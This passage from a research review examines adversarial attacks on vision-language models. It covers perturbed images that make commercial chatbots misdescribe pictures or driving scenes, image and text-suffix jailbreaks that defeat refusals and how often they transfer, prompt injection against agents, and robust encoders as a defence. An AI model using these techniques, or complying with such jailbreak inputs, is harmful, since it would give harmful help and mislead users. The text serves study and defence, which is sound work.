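Zhang and colleagues tested GDA and several older attacks on models whose encoders varied in their similarity to the surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14. Their attacks are untargeted and use a budget of 8/255, so the rates are not comparable with those above. GDA succeeded 55% of the time on LLaVA, which uses the surrogate's encoder, but 41% on InternVL3 and 39% on Qwen2.5-VL, which use other encoders. A dissimilar encoder therefore lowered GDA's success rate by about 15 points.

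However, two systems with the same encoder can respond very differently. An older attack in the same benchmark changed 97% of captions from OpenFlamingo but 42% from LLaVA, although both use CLIP ViT-L/14. That gap is about three times as wide as the gap between LLaVA and the two models with other encoders. OpenFlamingo often mislabels unaltered pictures, so the attack may not have caused some of its wrong captions. The rest of the difference presumably arises after the encoder.

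A single surrogate worked less well on commercial models, so Zhang and colleagues used three CLIP encoders together and randomly varied the picture during optimisation. GDA then changed 82% of captions from GPT-5.4, 80% from GPT-4o and 67% from Gemini 2.0 Flash. All three rates are higher than the 55% on LLaVA, even though the attacker had LLaVA's own encoder. Several independent surrogates may therefore help an attacker more than one shared encoder, but the comparison is loose because the two set-ups differ in more than the number of surrogates.

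An ensemble helps partly because it is hard to know in advance which surrogate resembles the target. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 images to measure how strongly adversarial pictures computed on one encoder affected another. Their score ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 for transfer from one CLIP model to another, but only from 0.09 to 0.27 for transfer from CLIP to DINOv2.

M-Attack-V2's success rate on Claude 3.7 ranged from 5% to 70% across four different pairs of surrogates. The pair that did best on Claude did worst on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no pair was best for every target. Success on Claude 3.7 varied much less with sets of four encoders, from 59% to 73%. A failed attack built on one or two surrogates is therefore weak evidence that a target is robust.

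VISTA, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, gets its extra information from a second kind of surrogate. It hides parts of a picture, prompts a vision-language model to describe what remains, and uses the changes in the answers to decide which regions to alter. That model can be the target or an open model, Qwen3-VL. With Qwen3-VL and no queries to the target, VISTA succeeded on 93% of pictures against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the target raised these rates by only four to six percentage points.

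Removing the guidance from the version that queries the target lowered success from 97% to 91% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that attacks fail when the surrogate and the target rely on different parts of the picture. It also suggests that the way a generative model answers can provide information about another generative model that CLIP's vectors do not.

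*ADVEDM* (2025) measures how losing access to the target's encoder affects an attack. Its attacks are more precise than those above, making the model omit one object from its description or add one that isn't there without changing the rest. When the attacker had the target's encoder, the attacks removed the chosen object from 76.8% of descriptions and added one to 70.2% across five open models.

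The researchers then attacked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, using four public encoders as surrogates. Removal worked on 57.7% of pictures, about 20 points fewer than before, and the success rate for addition fell by about 30 points. Because the targets changed too, these drops don't cleanly measure how much the encoder matters. The perturbation budget also doubled, from 8/255 to 16/255, which should have helped the attacker, so the drops might well have been larger with the original budget.

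### Whether newer models are harder to fool

M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI's models appears to have dropped sharply, from more than 90% on GPT-4o and 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra. Zhao and colleagues ran the tests on GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra themselves, with the same budget and success threshold, but they changed the model that judged the answers from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol. They also allowed random variation in the newer models' answers, which they had switched off for the older ones.

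A stricter judge would lower the scores of every target, but with GPT-6.1 Sol as judge, M-Attack still scored 95% on Grok 4.7, 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Counting keywords in the answers shows the same pattern. On the loosest version of that count, M-Attack scored 89% on GPT-5, 97% on Grok 4.7 and 51% on GPT-6 Astra. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the GPT-6 models rather than the judge. Zhao and colleagues do not report having one judge score GPT-5's and GPT-6 Astra's answers to the same pictures, which would test this directly.

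Newer models are not generally harder to fool. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack worked on only 9% of pictures on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Zhao and colleagues got 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two teams used different judges and pictures, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 76-point gap. The success rate on Gemini hardly changed, at 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Zhang and colleagues' untargeted tests, GPT-5.4 was no more robust than GPT-4o.

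Something seems to have changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6, but these experiments don't show what. It could be a new encoder, training on altered pictures, or different image processing.

M-Attack is also an old attack now, and its falling success rate overstates how much safer the targets have become. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100% of pictures against GPT-5 and, with the extra surrogates, on 73% against GPT-6 Astra. By this comparison the newer model is more robust, but the attack still succeeds on most pictures.

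### How researchers decide that an attack worked

In most of these tests, the judge never sees a picture. The target model describes the altered picture and, separately, the attacker's chosen picture. Another language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.3 or more counts as a success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show how much depends on that number. These are success rates for the version of VISTA that queries the target:

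| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The usual threshold of 0.3 is low, but it agrees well with human judgment. Three people read 300 answers without knowing the judge's verdicts and decided by majority whether each answer matched the chosen picture. They counted 77.7% as successes, compared with the judge's 79.3%, and agreed with the judge on 93.7% of the answers. So 0.3 seems a fair threshold for deciding whether the model roughly described the chosen picture. An attacker who needs a particular detail in the answer will probably succeed much less often.

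Keyword matching better shows how much detail from the chosen picture appears in the model's answer. People choose a few keywords for each chosen picture, and a language model checks which of them the answer mentions or implies. M-Attack-V2 scored 60% on GPT-6 Astra by the judge's criterion. With keyword matching, 69% of the answers matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 50% matched at least half, and 20% matched all of them.

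The loosest keyword test also counts some answers as successes by chance. AttackVLM almost never succeeds on GPT-6 Astra according to the judge, yet 13% to 14% of the model's answers pass this keyword test, presumably because common words such as "person" or "water" fit many pictures. In the experiment on 1,000 pairs, the rate was 9% to 10%.

Zhang and colleagues' judge has a similar problem. One of the weaker attacks in their benchmark did not reduce the average CLIP similarity between LLaVA's captions and the original photos, yet the judge counted 17.6% of the captions as successful attacks. Some of these are probably ordinary captioning errors, but the benchmark's main results don't include the judge's rate for unaltered photos, which would show how many.

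The judge can also be one of the models under attack, as when GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own descriptions along with those of the other targets. In the larger test, GPT-6 Astra supplied keywords for 900 of the 1,000 chosen pictures. Zhao and colleagues compared its keywords with human ones on the other 100, and the two sets led to the same verdict in 87% to 93% of cases.

CLIP similarity takes fewer resources than a judge but is easier to misuse. Suppose a researcher alters a picture of a panda until CLIP matches it to a photo of a dog, and then uses CLIP to check whether a chatbot's caption fits the altered picture. If the chatbot correctly writes "a panda", CLIP gives the caption a low score because CLIP is the model that the attack fooled. The researcher would record a successful attack even though the chatbot made no mistake. Using CLIP to compare the altered picture with the dog photo would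 be even worse, because the attack was designed to raise that score and the chatbot's output doesn't affect it.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this error by comparing each caption with the original photo. They also report scores from five CLIP models, including the attacked one. A subtler bias is still possible, because an attack may produce captions that score especially low with the encoder used to compute the attack.

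Zhang and colleagues' results show no sign that scoring captions with the attacked encoder inflates the measured effect. GDA lowered the average similarity of LLaVA's captions by 0.026 when measured with the attacked encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, and by 0.014 to 0.019 when measured with the other four. The attacked encoder's drop is about 1.6 times the average of the others, but the ratio is also about 1.6 for another attack in the benchmark, whose developers computed it on BLIP-2, which has a different encoder. The ratios are similar for captions from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 as well. CLIP ViT-L/14's scores therefore seem to fall more for wrong captions in general. This check was possible only because Zhang and colleagues reported each encoder's score separately.

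### From a wrong description to harm

Most of these experiments sent pictures through developer APIs. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand to the ordinary websites for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.5-Flash. They report an overall success rate of 92%, which is surprisingly high, since the same version of VISTA averaged 79% in the main test. If each website received the same number of pictures, the attack must have worked on Claude at least 76% of the time, even if it never failed on the other two, compared with 64% in the main test.

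The paper does not explain how the researchers chose the 100 pictures, so they may have chosen ones that had already worked. It also gives no separate rates for the three products. The test is good evidence that altered pictures can survive a website's image processing, but 92% is not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

Mild processing is a poor defence. In a separate test on 50 pictures, VISTA still succeeded at least 90% of the time on GPT-5 after JPEG compression. Averaging neighbouring pixels lowered its success rate from 94% to 56%. Zhao and colleagues tried a stronger defence, in which an image generator adds noise to the picture and then reconstructs it. At the stronger of two settings, this cut M-Attack-V2's success rate to 8% or less on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. But at that setting the defence comes close to generating a new picture, and it loses details that a user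 may need.

More reasoning did not protect the models. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against GPT-5 on 96% to 100% of pictures at all three levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes flagged part of a picture as odd and zoomed in on it, but still described something close to the attacker's picture.

An attack that changes a model's description of a picture may still do little harm. *ADVEDM* tested this on models that make driving decisions. Two versions of AttackVLM, with access to each target's encoder, removed a chosen object from 83% and 85% of descriptions of ordinary pictures, but only 15% and 11% of the other objects remained. In one driving example, a model under an older attack described a plate of fruit and a cat instead of a road, and declined to make a decision. On two sets of road pictures, the AttackVLM versions produced the intended wrong decision only 14% to 17%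 of the time.

The more precise attacks were far more dangerous. If an attack hides the truck ahead from a model but leaves the green light visible, the model will output a confident instruction to accelerate. *ADVEDM*'s attacks caused the intended wrong decision in 72% to 81% of road scenes on average. In tabletop images, attacks that removed an object misled models for planning a robot arm's movements 69% of the time, and attacks that added one did so 65% of the time.

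An attacker needs the target's encoder to reach these rates, and the driving tests used still pictures. A moving car's cameras would capture the same truck in many frames, and the car might also have other sensors. The attack's success on GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude was measured on ordinary picture descriptions, so we don't know how often an attacker without the encoder could change a driving decision.

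In a medical case study, Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to choose among four diagnoses. It got 61% wrong. They report no error rate for the unaltered X-rays, and two of the diagnoses, COVID-19 and lung opacity, are hard to tell apart even without an attack, so GPT-4.1 may have gotten some of these wrong anyway.

The attacker also has to get the altered picture to the model. In the driving and robot tests, this means changing the image file after the camera has taken it. *ADVEDM* suggests that an attacker could do this by intercepting network traffic, but acknowledges that this method has limited flexibility and leaves printed patches to future work. An online seller supplies the product photo and can alter it before uploading it. The watch experiment is therefore closer to a practical threat than the driving tests, although a bad purchase does less harm than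 a crash.

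## Adversarial inputs meant to defeat refusals

Some attackers want a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with fraud. An input that gets a model to comply is a jailbreak, and it can be an image or a piece of text. Image jailbreaks mostly don't transfer between models as readily as photos meant to make a model describe them wrongly. If they did, anyone with a good open model could use it to get harmful help from closed ones.

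### Images that break one model and no other

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) computed jailbreak images on some open vision-language models and tried them on others. They used more than 40 models, most from the Prismatic suite. Each image had to work with many different harmful requests. The pixels could take any value, so the images did not need to look like ordinary photos. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

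The first attacks optimised images against 30 models, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on within about 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other model. Targets that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model were no more vulnerable than the rest. Safety training of the language model also made no difference to transfer, so strong refusals in the targets don't explain why the attacks failed to transfer.

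Optimising an image against several models at once didn't make it work on other models. For each of three groups of eight models, the researchers computed a single image that jailbroke all eight, even on requests they had not used in the optimisation. None of the three images jailbroke a model outside its group. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as jailbreaking one.

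Schaeffer and colleagues got transfer only when the targets were nearly copies of the attacked model. Four of their models started from the same CLIP encoder, language model and random projector weights, and differed only in their training data. An image computed on one of them raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model scored about 87.5%.

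Further training of the same model also weakened the effect. The researchers computed an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later checkpoints. After three passes through the data, the model scored about 40% with the image, not far above its score of about 30% without an attack.

Some developers train the projector and the language model together from the start (one-stage training), while others first train the projector alone (two-stage training). An adversarial image computed on a one-stage model had no effect on a two-stage model that started from identical weights. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical to transfer.

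Attacking several models closely related to the target did produce strong transfer. Transfer improved as the number of related models rose from one to two to eight, and with eight the target's score came close to the maximum. The two-stage model still resisted. An outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model, but a product built by lightly fine-tuning a public model might be easier to approximate.

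Schaeffer and colleagues report that they made serious efforts to create transferable image jailbreaks and largely failed. They do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible, and they say that a different way of optimising the images might have given very different results.

One of their suggestions is that images offer too many ways to break a particular model. A text attack with 20 tokens, each chosen from at most 160,000, has no more than

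$$160{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{104}$$

possible forms. Their images have 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, and every value has 256 levels, which gives

$$256^{786{,}432} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

possible images. With that much freedom, an optimiser can probably find an image that suits eight models and no ninth. But this can't be the whole explanation. A perturbation budget of 16/255 still allows up to 33 levels per colour value, or about 10^1,200,000 images of the same size, and images made under that limit often do transfer when the attacker only wants a wrong description.

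*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) attacked a different kind of system, the Chameleon models, which process images and text together in one network. Again, the images did not transfer to other models.

### Newer image attacks

The negative result no longer holds for every attack. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) computed one image on an open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested it on five other open models, some from unrelated families, and on three commercial models. The table shows how often the targets gave harmful answers, averaged over the models in each row.

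| Requests and targets | No attack | Two older attacks | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.6% | 41.5% and 20.0% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench, five open models | 6.0% | 5.6% and 5.2% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.1% | 28.2% and 21.8% | 58.5% |
| Mixed requests, three commercial models | 20.0% | 11.5% and 14.6% | 32.3% |

Tests of the older attacks on newer models reproduce Schaeffer and colleagues' finding. One attack succeeded on 98% of SafeBench requests on the surrogate, but on the other open models it did worse than no attack. The new attack, however, clearly transfers between open models.

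Its success rates don't measure the effect of the image alone, though. One target, LLaVA-1.6, already answered 80% of the SafeBench requests harmfully without an attack. Cui and colleagues also reworded the requests, and they tested the new wording without the image on four of the open models. On SafeBench, the rewording made no difference on average, so the rise came from adding the image. On AdvBench, the rewording alone raised the average success rate from about 6% to about 25%, almost entirely because of LLaVA, and adding the image raised it to 58%.

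The evidence on commercial models is much weaker. The tests covered only small models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and excluded the most harmful requests. Attack success rose by 10 to 14 percentage points on each model, but the main results don't separate the effect of the image from that of the wording. In tests on open models, transfer generally got worse as the target got larger, so these rates may not hold for leading systems.

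The attack in *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) beat an older attack, which used hand-designed images, by 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the newer method learns from how target models respond to earlier attacks, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can succeed using surrogates alone. It is still unclear whether an image computed only on open models can defeat the refusals of a leading commercial model.

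### The dispute over text suffixes

Text jailbreaks seemed to transfer much better. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to compute short, mostly nonsensical suffixes. They added these to 388 harmful requests and sent the requests to commercial models.

| Target | Request alone | Best of three suffixes | At least one of four suffixes works |
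|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix joins the other three. The PaLM-2 figures use a lenient measure of success, because the researchers sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful.

The most impressive result, on GPT-3.5, may also be the least informative about independent surrogates. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it was partly an imitation of the target. Zou and colleagues note this and suggest it may be why GPT-3.5 was so much more vulnerable than Claude 2.

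Meade, Patel and Reddy then tested the method on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They computed three suffixes on each of the surrogate groups that had worked best in 2023 and measured how much the suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

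These three models had all gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models fine-tuned only on examples of good answers were much easier to break. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Suffixes computed on the 13B version itself raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Many of the attacks therefore had little effect that could transfer.

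The two sets of results are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They averaged over their suffixes, whereas the table above gives the result for the best suffix or counts a success if any suffix works. The best suffix matters to an attacker who can try several, while a researcher needs the average to estimate whether a single suffix from a surrogate will work on a new model. Meade and colleagues don't deny that transferable suffixes exist, and in the 2025 journal version of their paper they changed "not universal" to "not consistently transferable".

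The commercial results also went out of date quickly. By June 2024, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), transferred suffixes from the same method succeeded only about 5% of the time on GPT models, probably because OpenAI had patched them. Developers can build defences against published attack strings, so the later failure of those strings doesn't show that new ones would fail.

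Recent evidence on text is mixed, and much of it points to weak transfer between unrelated models. Gupta and colleagues found that text suffixes transferred among some of the Prismatic models on which image jailbreaks had failed. But in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), suffixes computed on Mistral-7B never worked on Gemma.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Strings computed on small open models worked on those models up to about a quarter of the time but did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacks developed by querying GPT-5 itself succeeded about 5% of the time. These attacks aim to hijack an agent rather than defeat a refusal, but the gap between small open models and a frontier model looks much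 the same.

Suffixes can fail to transfer for reasons other than safety training. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) computed suffixes for a harmless task, making models answer in German. A suffix from Qwen3-1.7B worked for 95% of prompts on the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B, but for 60% on the larger Qwen3-4B. A suffix from Gemma-2-2B worked for 90% of prompts on that model, but for only 5% on Gemma-2-9B. Developers don't train models to refuse to answer in German, so larger models seem to respond differently to such suffixes even when safety training isn't a factor.

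### What makes a suffix transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside four language models for an explanation. They computed 10,000 suffixes per model and compared successful transfers with failures. Their main measure uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts:

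$$v = \bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

If a prompt p produces the activations a_p, and the same prompt with suffix s produces a_{p+s}, then the suffix's push away from refusal is

$$\text{push} = (a_p - a_{p+s}) \cdot v$$

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to succeed on prompts they weren't computed for. Prompts that started out less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two prompts explained at most about 5% of the variation in success.

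Adversarial suffixes computed on Llama 3.2, which was hard to break, worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than suffixes computed on Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. A model that is easy to break may therefore be a poor surrogate for a well-defended one.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak transfers better if it works strongly on the surrogate and if the two models represent text similarly. Training the surrogate on the target's answers to harmless prompts also increased transfer. This supports the suspicion that jailbreaks developed on Vicuna worked well against GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

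### Refusals weaken when a language model gains vision

Safety results can also fail to carry over from a component to the system that contains it. A developer might choose a language model that reliably refuses harmful requests, attach a vision encoder, and find that the combined system no longer refuses them.

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2 Chat 7B to accept images, after removing unsafe text and pictures from the training data. On text-only tests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On tests with images, which the original model could not take, the rate was 96.2%. The model's other language abilities hardly changed.

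The same training also reduced the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, from 68% to under 20%. So the model seems to have lost some of its general tendency to refuse, including refusals that users don't want.

Extra safety training afterwards cut harmful answers to 0.7% on both kinds of test, but the model refused 73% of the harmless requests and did much worse on one of three image-understanding tests. When Lee and colleagues instead mixed safety examples into the vision training, harmful answers fell to 3.1% on tests with images but stayed at 44.8% on text. A safety fix that works for one type of input may therefore do little for the other.

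Adding an image can weaken a model's refusals, even without further training. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 7B harmful requests paired with harmless images that it didn't need in order to answer.

| Input | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% |
| Request and a written caption of the picture | 5.5% |
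| Request and the picture | 61.5% |
| Request and the picture with added noise | 57.2% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.9% |

The model's weights are the same in every row, and a blank image contains no information about the request. The effect was smaller but still large in the 13B version of LLaVA, where unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 31.8% with the picture and 38.5% with a blank image. On requests taken from jailbreak prompts shared online, the 7B model's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 12.7% to 21.5%.

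Liu and colleagues think an image shifts the language model's internal vectors into a region that its safety training did not cover. They tested this by moving the vectors back towards where text-only requests put them. The rate of unsafe answers to requests with images fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, with little loss on general tests. This is good evidence that the shift causes at least much of the problem.

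LLaVA still refused almost all text-only requests in this experiment, while the model that Lee and colleagues trained answered more than half of the text-only requests in their test. The two teams used different language models, requests and judges, and how much a model's refusal of text-only requests weakens probably depends on those choices. But in both cases, a developer who tested only the language model would have badly underestimated how often the finished system gives harmful answers to requests with images.

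These results also show that a target model can be unsafe even when image jailbreaks optimised on another model fail against it. An open vision-language model can resist such images and still answer many harmful requests when given an ordinary photo.

### Why wrong descriptions transfer and broken refusals mostly don't

Images altered within tight per-pixel limits now cause leading commercial models to misdescribe them more than half the time. But images meant to defeat refusals usually fail on models other than those used to create them, even when the attacker can set every pixel freely. The most likely reason is that separately trained encoders represent a picture's content along shared directions, while the way a picture affects behaviour is specific to each language model.

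An attacker can make a system describe a panda as a dog by getting its encoder to produce roughly the vectors it would produce for a dog. The attacker doesn't need to target the projector or language model separately, because the developers have already trained them to turn such vectors into the word "dog".

Developers have no similar reason to make a particular pattern of pixels mean "comply with this request", because handling ordinary pictures doesn't require it. An attacker who optimises an image through a whole vision-language model can still find a pattern that has this effect, but the effect may depend on quirks in how that model's projector handles unusual vectors and how its language model reacts. A second projector can agree with the first on every ordinary photo and still treat the attacker's image quite differently.

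This explanation is an inference, because none of these experiments compared the two goals under equal conditions. It fits the failure to transfer between one-stage and two-stage models, which started with the same parts but learned to connect them differently. It also fits the strong transfer from eight close relatives. Cui and colleagues' more transferable images contained shapes resembling letters, which they think different models recognise in similar ways. If so, those images may work partly through their visible content, as misleading photos do.

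A blank image weakened refusals in all three models that Liu and colleagues tested, so some of the ways that images make models comply must be common to several systems. However, all three models combined CLIP with Vicuna and may have been unusually alike.

The difference in transfer could also come from how the attacks are computed rather than from their goals. Researchers usually compute misleading photos on encoders, often several at once, but compute image jailbreaks through entire vision-language models. If misleading photos computed through a single vision-language model transferred as poorly as jailbreaks computed the same way, the goal would not explain the difference.

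A more direct test would keep one encoder and one language model fixed and train several projectors from different random starting points. If the explanation is right, misleading photos computed on one of these systems should work on the others, while image jailbreaks should mostly fail. The explanation would be wrong if both kinds of image transferred equally well. It would also be much less plausible if images with no recognisable content, computed only on unrelated open models, reliably defeated the refusals of leading commercial systems.

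## Robustness and backdoors passed on by a shared vision encoder

An attacker who can distort the vectors from CLIP's image encoder can change LLaVA's answers, so a developer might protect LLaVA by replacing that encoder with one whose vectors are harder to distort. The same replacement could protect every other model that uses CLIP's encoder. But a model may also inherit a hidden flaw, such as a backdoor, from an encoder that its developers downloaded.

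### How training makes an encoder robust

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network resist perturbations. At every training step, an algorithm looks for the small change to each picture that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. TeCoA, an early version for CLIP, defines damage as misclassification, so a perturbed photo of a dog should still match the text "a photo of a dog" better than the names of the other ImageNet classes.

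Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with using a TeCoA encoder in a vision-language model. TeCoA's training involves only ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the vectors for everything else. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, but a projector trained on the first would receive numbers twice as large if the encoder produced the second.

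Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. It starts from the original encoder φ_org and trains a new version φ to minimise this loss for each picture x:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The original encoder's vector for the clean picture is the fixed target. The algorithm uses ten steps to search for the altered picture whose vector in the new encoder is furthest from that target. It then adjusts the new encoder's weights to move that vector closer to the target. If the target is (3, 4) and the worst picture it finds produces (3, 1), the loss is the squared distance between them, 9.

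The clean picture is one of the allowed values of z, so the loss is at least the squared distance between the new and old vectors for that picture. A low loss therefore means that the new encoder gives clean pictures roughly the same vectors as the old one did. LLaVA's projector and language model were trained on the old vectors, so the developer can swap the encoder without retraining either of them.

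Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small changes to an image vector can't greatly change its similarity to any text. A change of 5% of the vector's original length shifts the cosine similarity by at most 0.10. This protects CLIP's ability to classify pictures, but it doesn't guarantee anything about LLaVA's answers. The proof covers CLIP's summary vector, not the patch vectors that LLaVA uses, and the loss never reaches zero in practice, so only experiments can show how well the swap works.

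FARE takes two passes through ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The number after a method's name below gives the perturbation budget in training, so FARE-4 means 4/255.

### What reaches the generated text

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different encoders. The attacks had white-box access to all of LLaVA and changed the image's pixels to make a correct caption less likely. The table shows CIDEr scores on 500 COCO photos. CIDEr measures how closely a caption agrees with human-written captions, and it can exceed 100.

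| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE-4 | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 106.8 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 15.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |

Sim-CLIP is another method that fine-tunes CLIP while keeping its vectors close to the original ones. The encoder's robustness carries over to the text LLaVA generates. Under adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, LLaVA keeps 57% of its caption score with Sim-CLIP but only 11% with plain CLIP.

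However, the figures at 4/255 come from a fairly weak attack with one correct caption and 100 steps. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, used several correct captions, then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the pictures that had held up. At 4/255, this cut the score with Sim-CLIP to 34.6, compared with 60.7 under the weaker attack. The two papers report identical scores for Sim-CLIP on clean pictures and under the stronger attack at 8/255, so they apparently tested the same model, and the difference at 4/255 comes from the attack.

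Robust encoders better protect LLaVA from attacks that try to make it output an exact sentence, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 pictures each. With plain CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded, even at 2/255. With FARE-4 or TeCoA-4, none succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255. The researchers ran each attack for 10,000 steps because shorter attacks failed much more often, which would have made the weaker encoders look safer than they are.

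They also tested whether an attack on one model works on another with the same encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder but have different language models. Adversarial pictures made using OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, from about 115 on clean pictures. When LLaVA used FARE-4 instead, its score on the same adversarial pictures was 108.8. This shows that replacing the encoder protects against pictures made for the old one, which is easier than resisting an attacker who knows about the new one.

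The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses only the vision encoder but still works on several vision-language models. The paper leaves transfer between architectures to future work.

### Building robustness in from the start

FARE and Sim-CLIP keep the new encoder's vectors close to CLIP's. That makes the swap possible, but it also limits how much the encoder can change to resist attacks. A developer can avoid this limit by using an encoder trained adversarially from the start, then training LLaVA's projector and language model to work with it. This takes far more compute than swapping encoders.

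*Robust-LLaVA* did this with large public encoders trained on perturbed images from a web-scale dataset. Under the stronger attack at 4/255, the best version scored 76.6 on COCO captions, compared with 35.1 for FARE-4. Its encoder has about a billion parameters and CLIP's has 304 million, so some of the gain could come from size. AdvXLCLIP-L in the table above is a fairer comparison because it is the same size as CLIP. It beat FARE-4 by 35 points under the stronger attack at 8/255.

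In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new CLIP-style encoder, ΔCLIP, to match perturbed images with their captions. They then built LLaVA on it, both with and without further adversarial training of the complete system.

| Version of LLaVA | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| TeCoA-4 | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 |
| FARE-4 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
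| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 |
| ΔCLIP, system trained at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 |
| ΔCLIP, system trained at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 |

These are also COCO caption scores under a strong attack like the one in *Robust-LLaVA*. Most of the improvement comes from the encoder, and training the rest of the system adds only a few points. ΔCLIP is also larger than the CLIP model in the first row.

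Adversarial training of the system doesn't work without a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with plain CLIP, the average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced the score to zero. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, and their model broke down completely. The language model probably can't learn to recover information that the encoder has lost.

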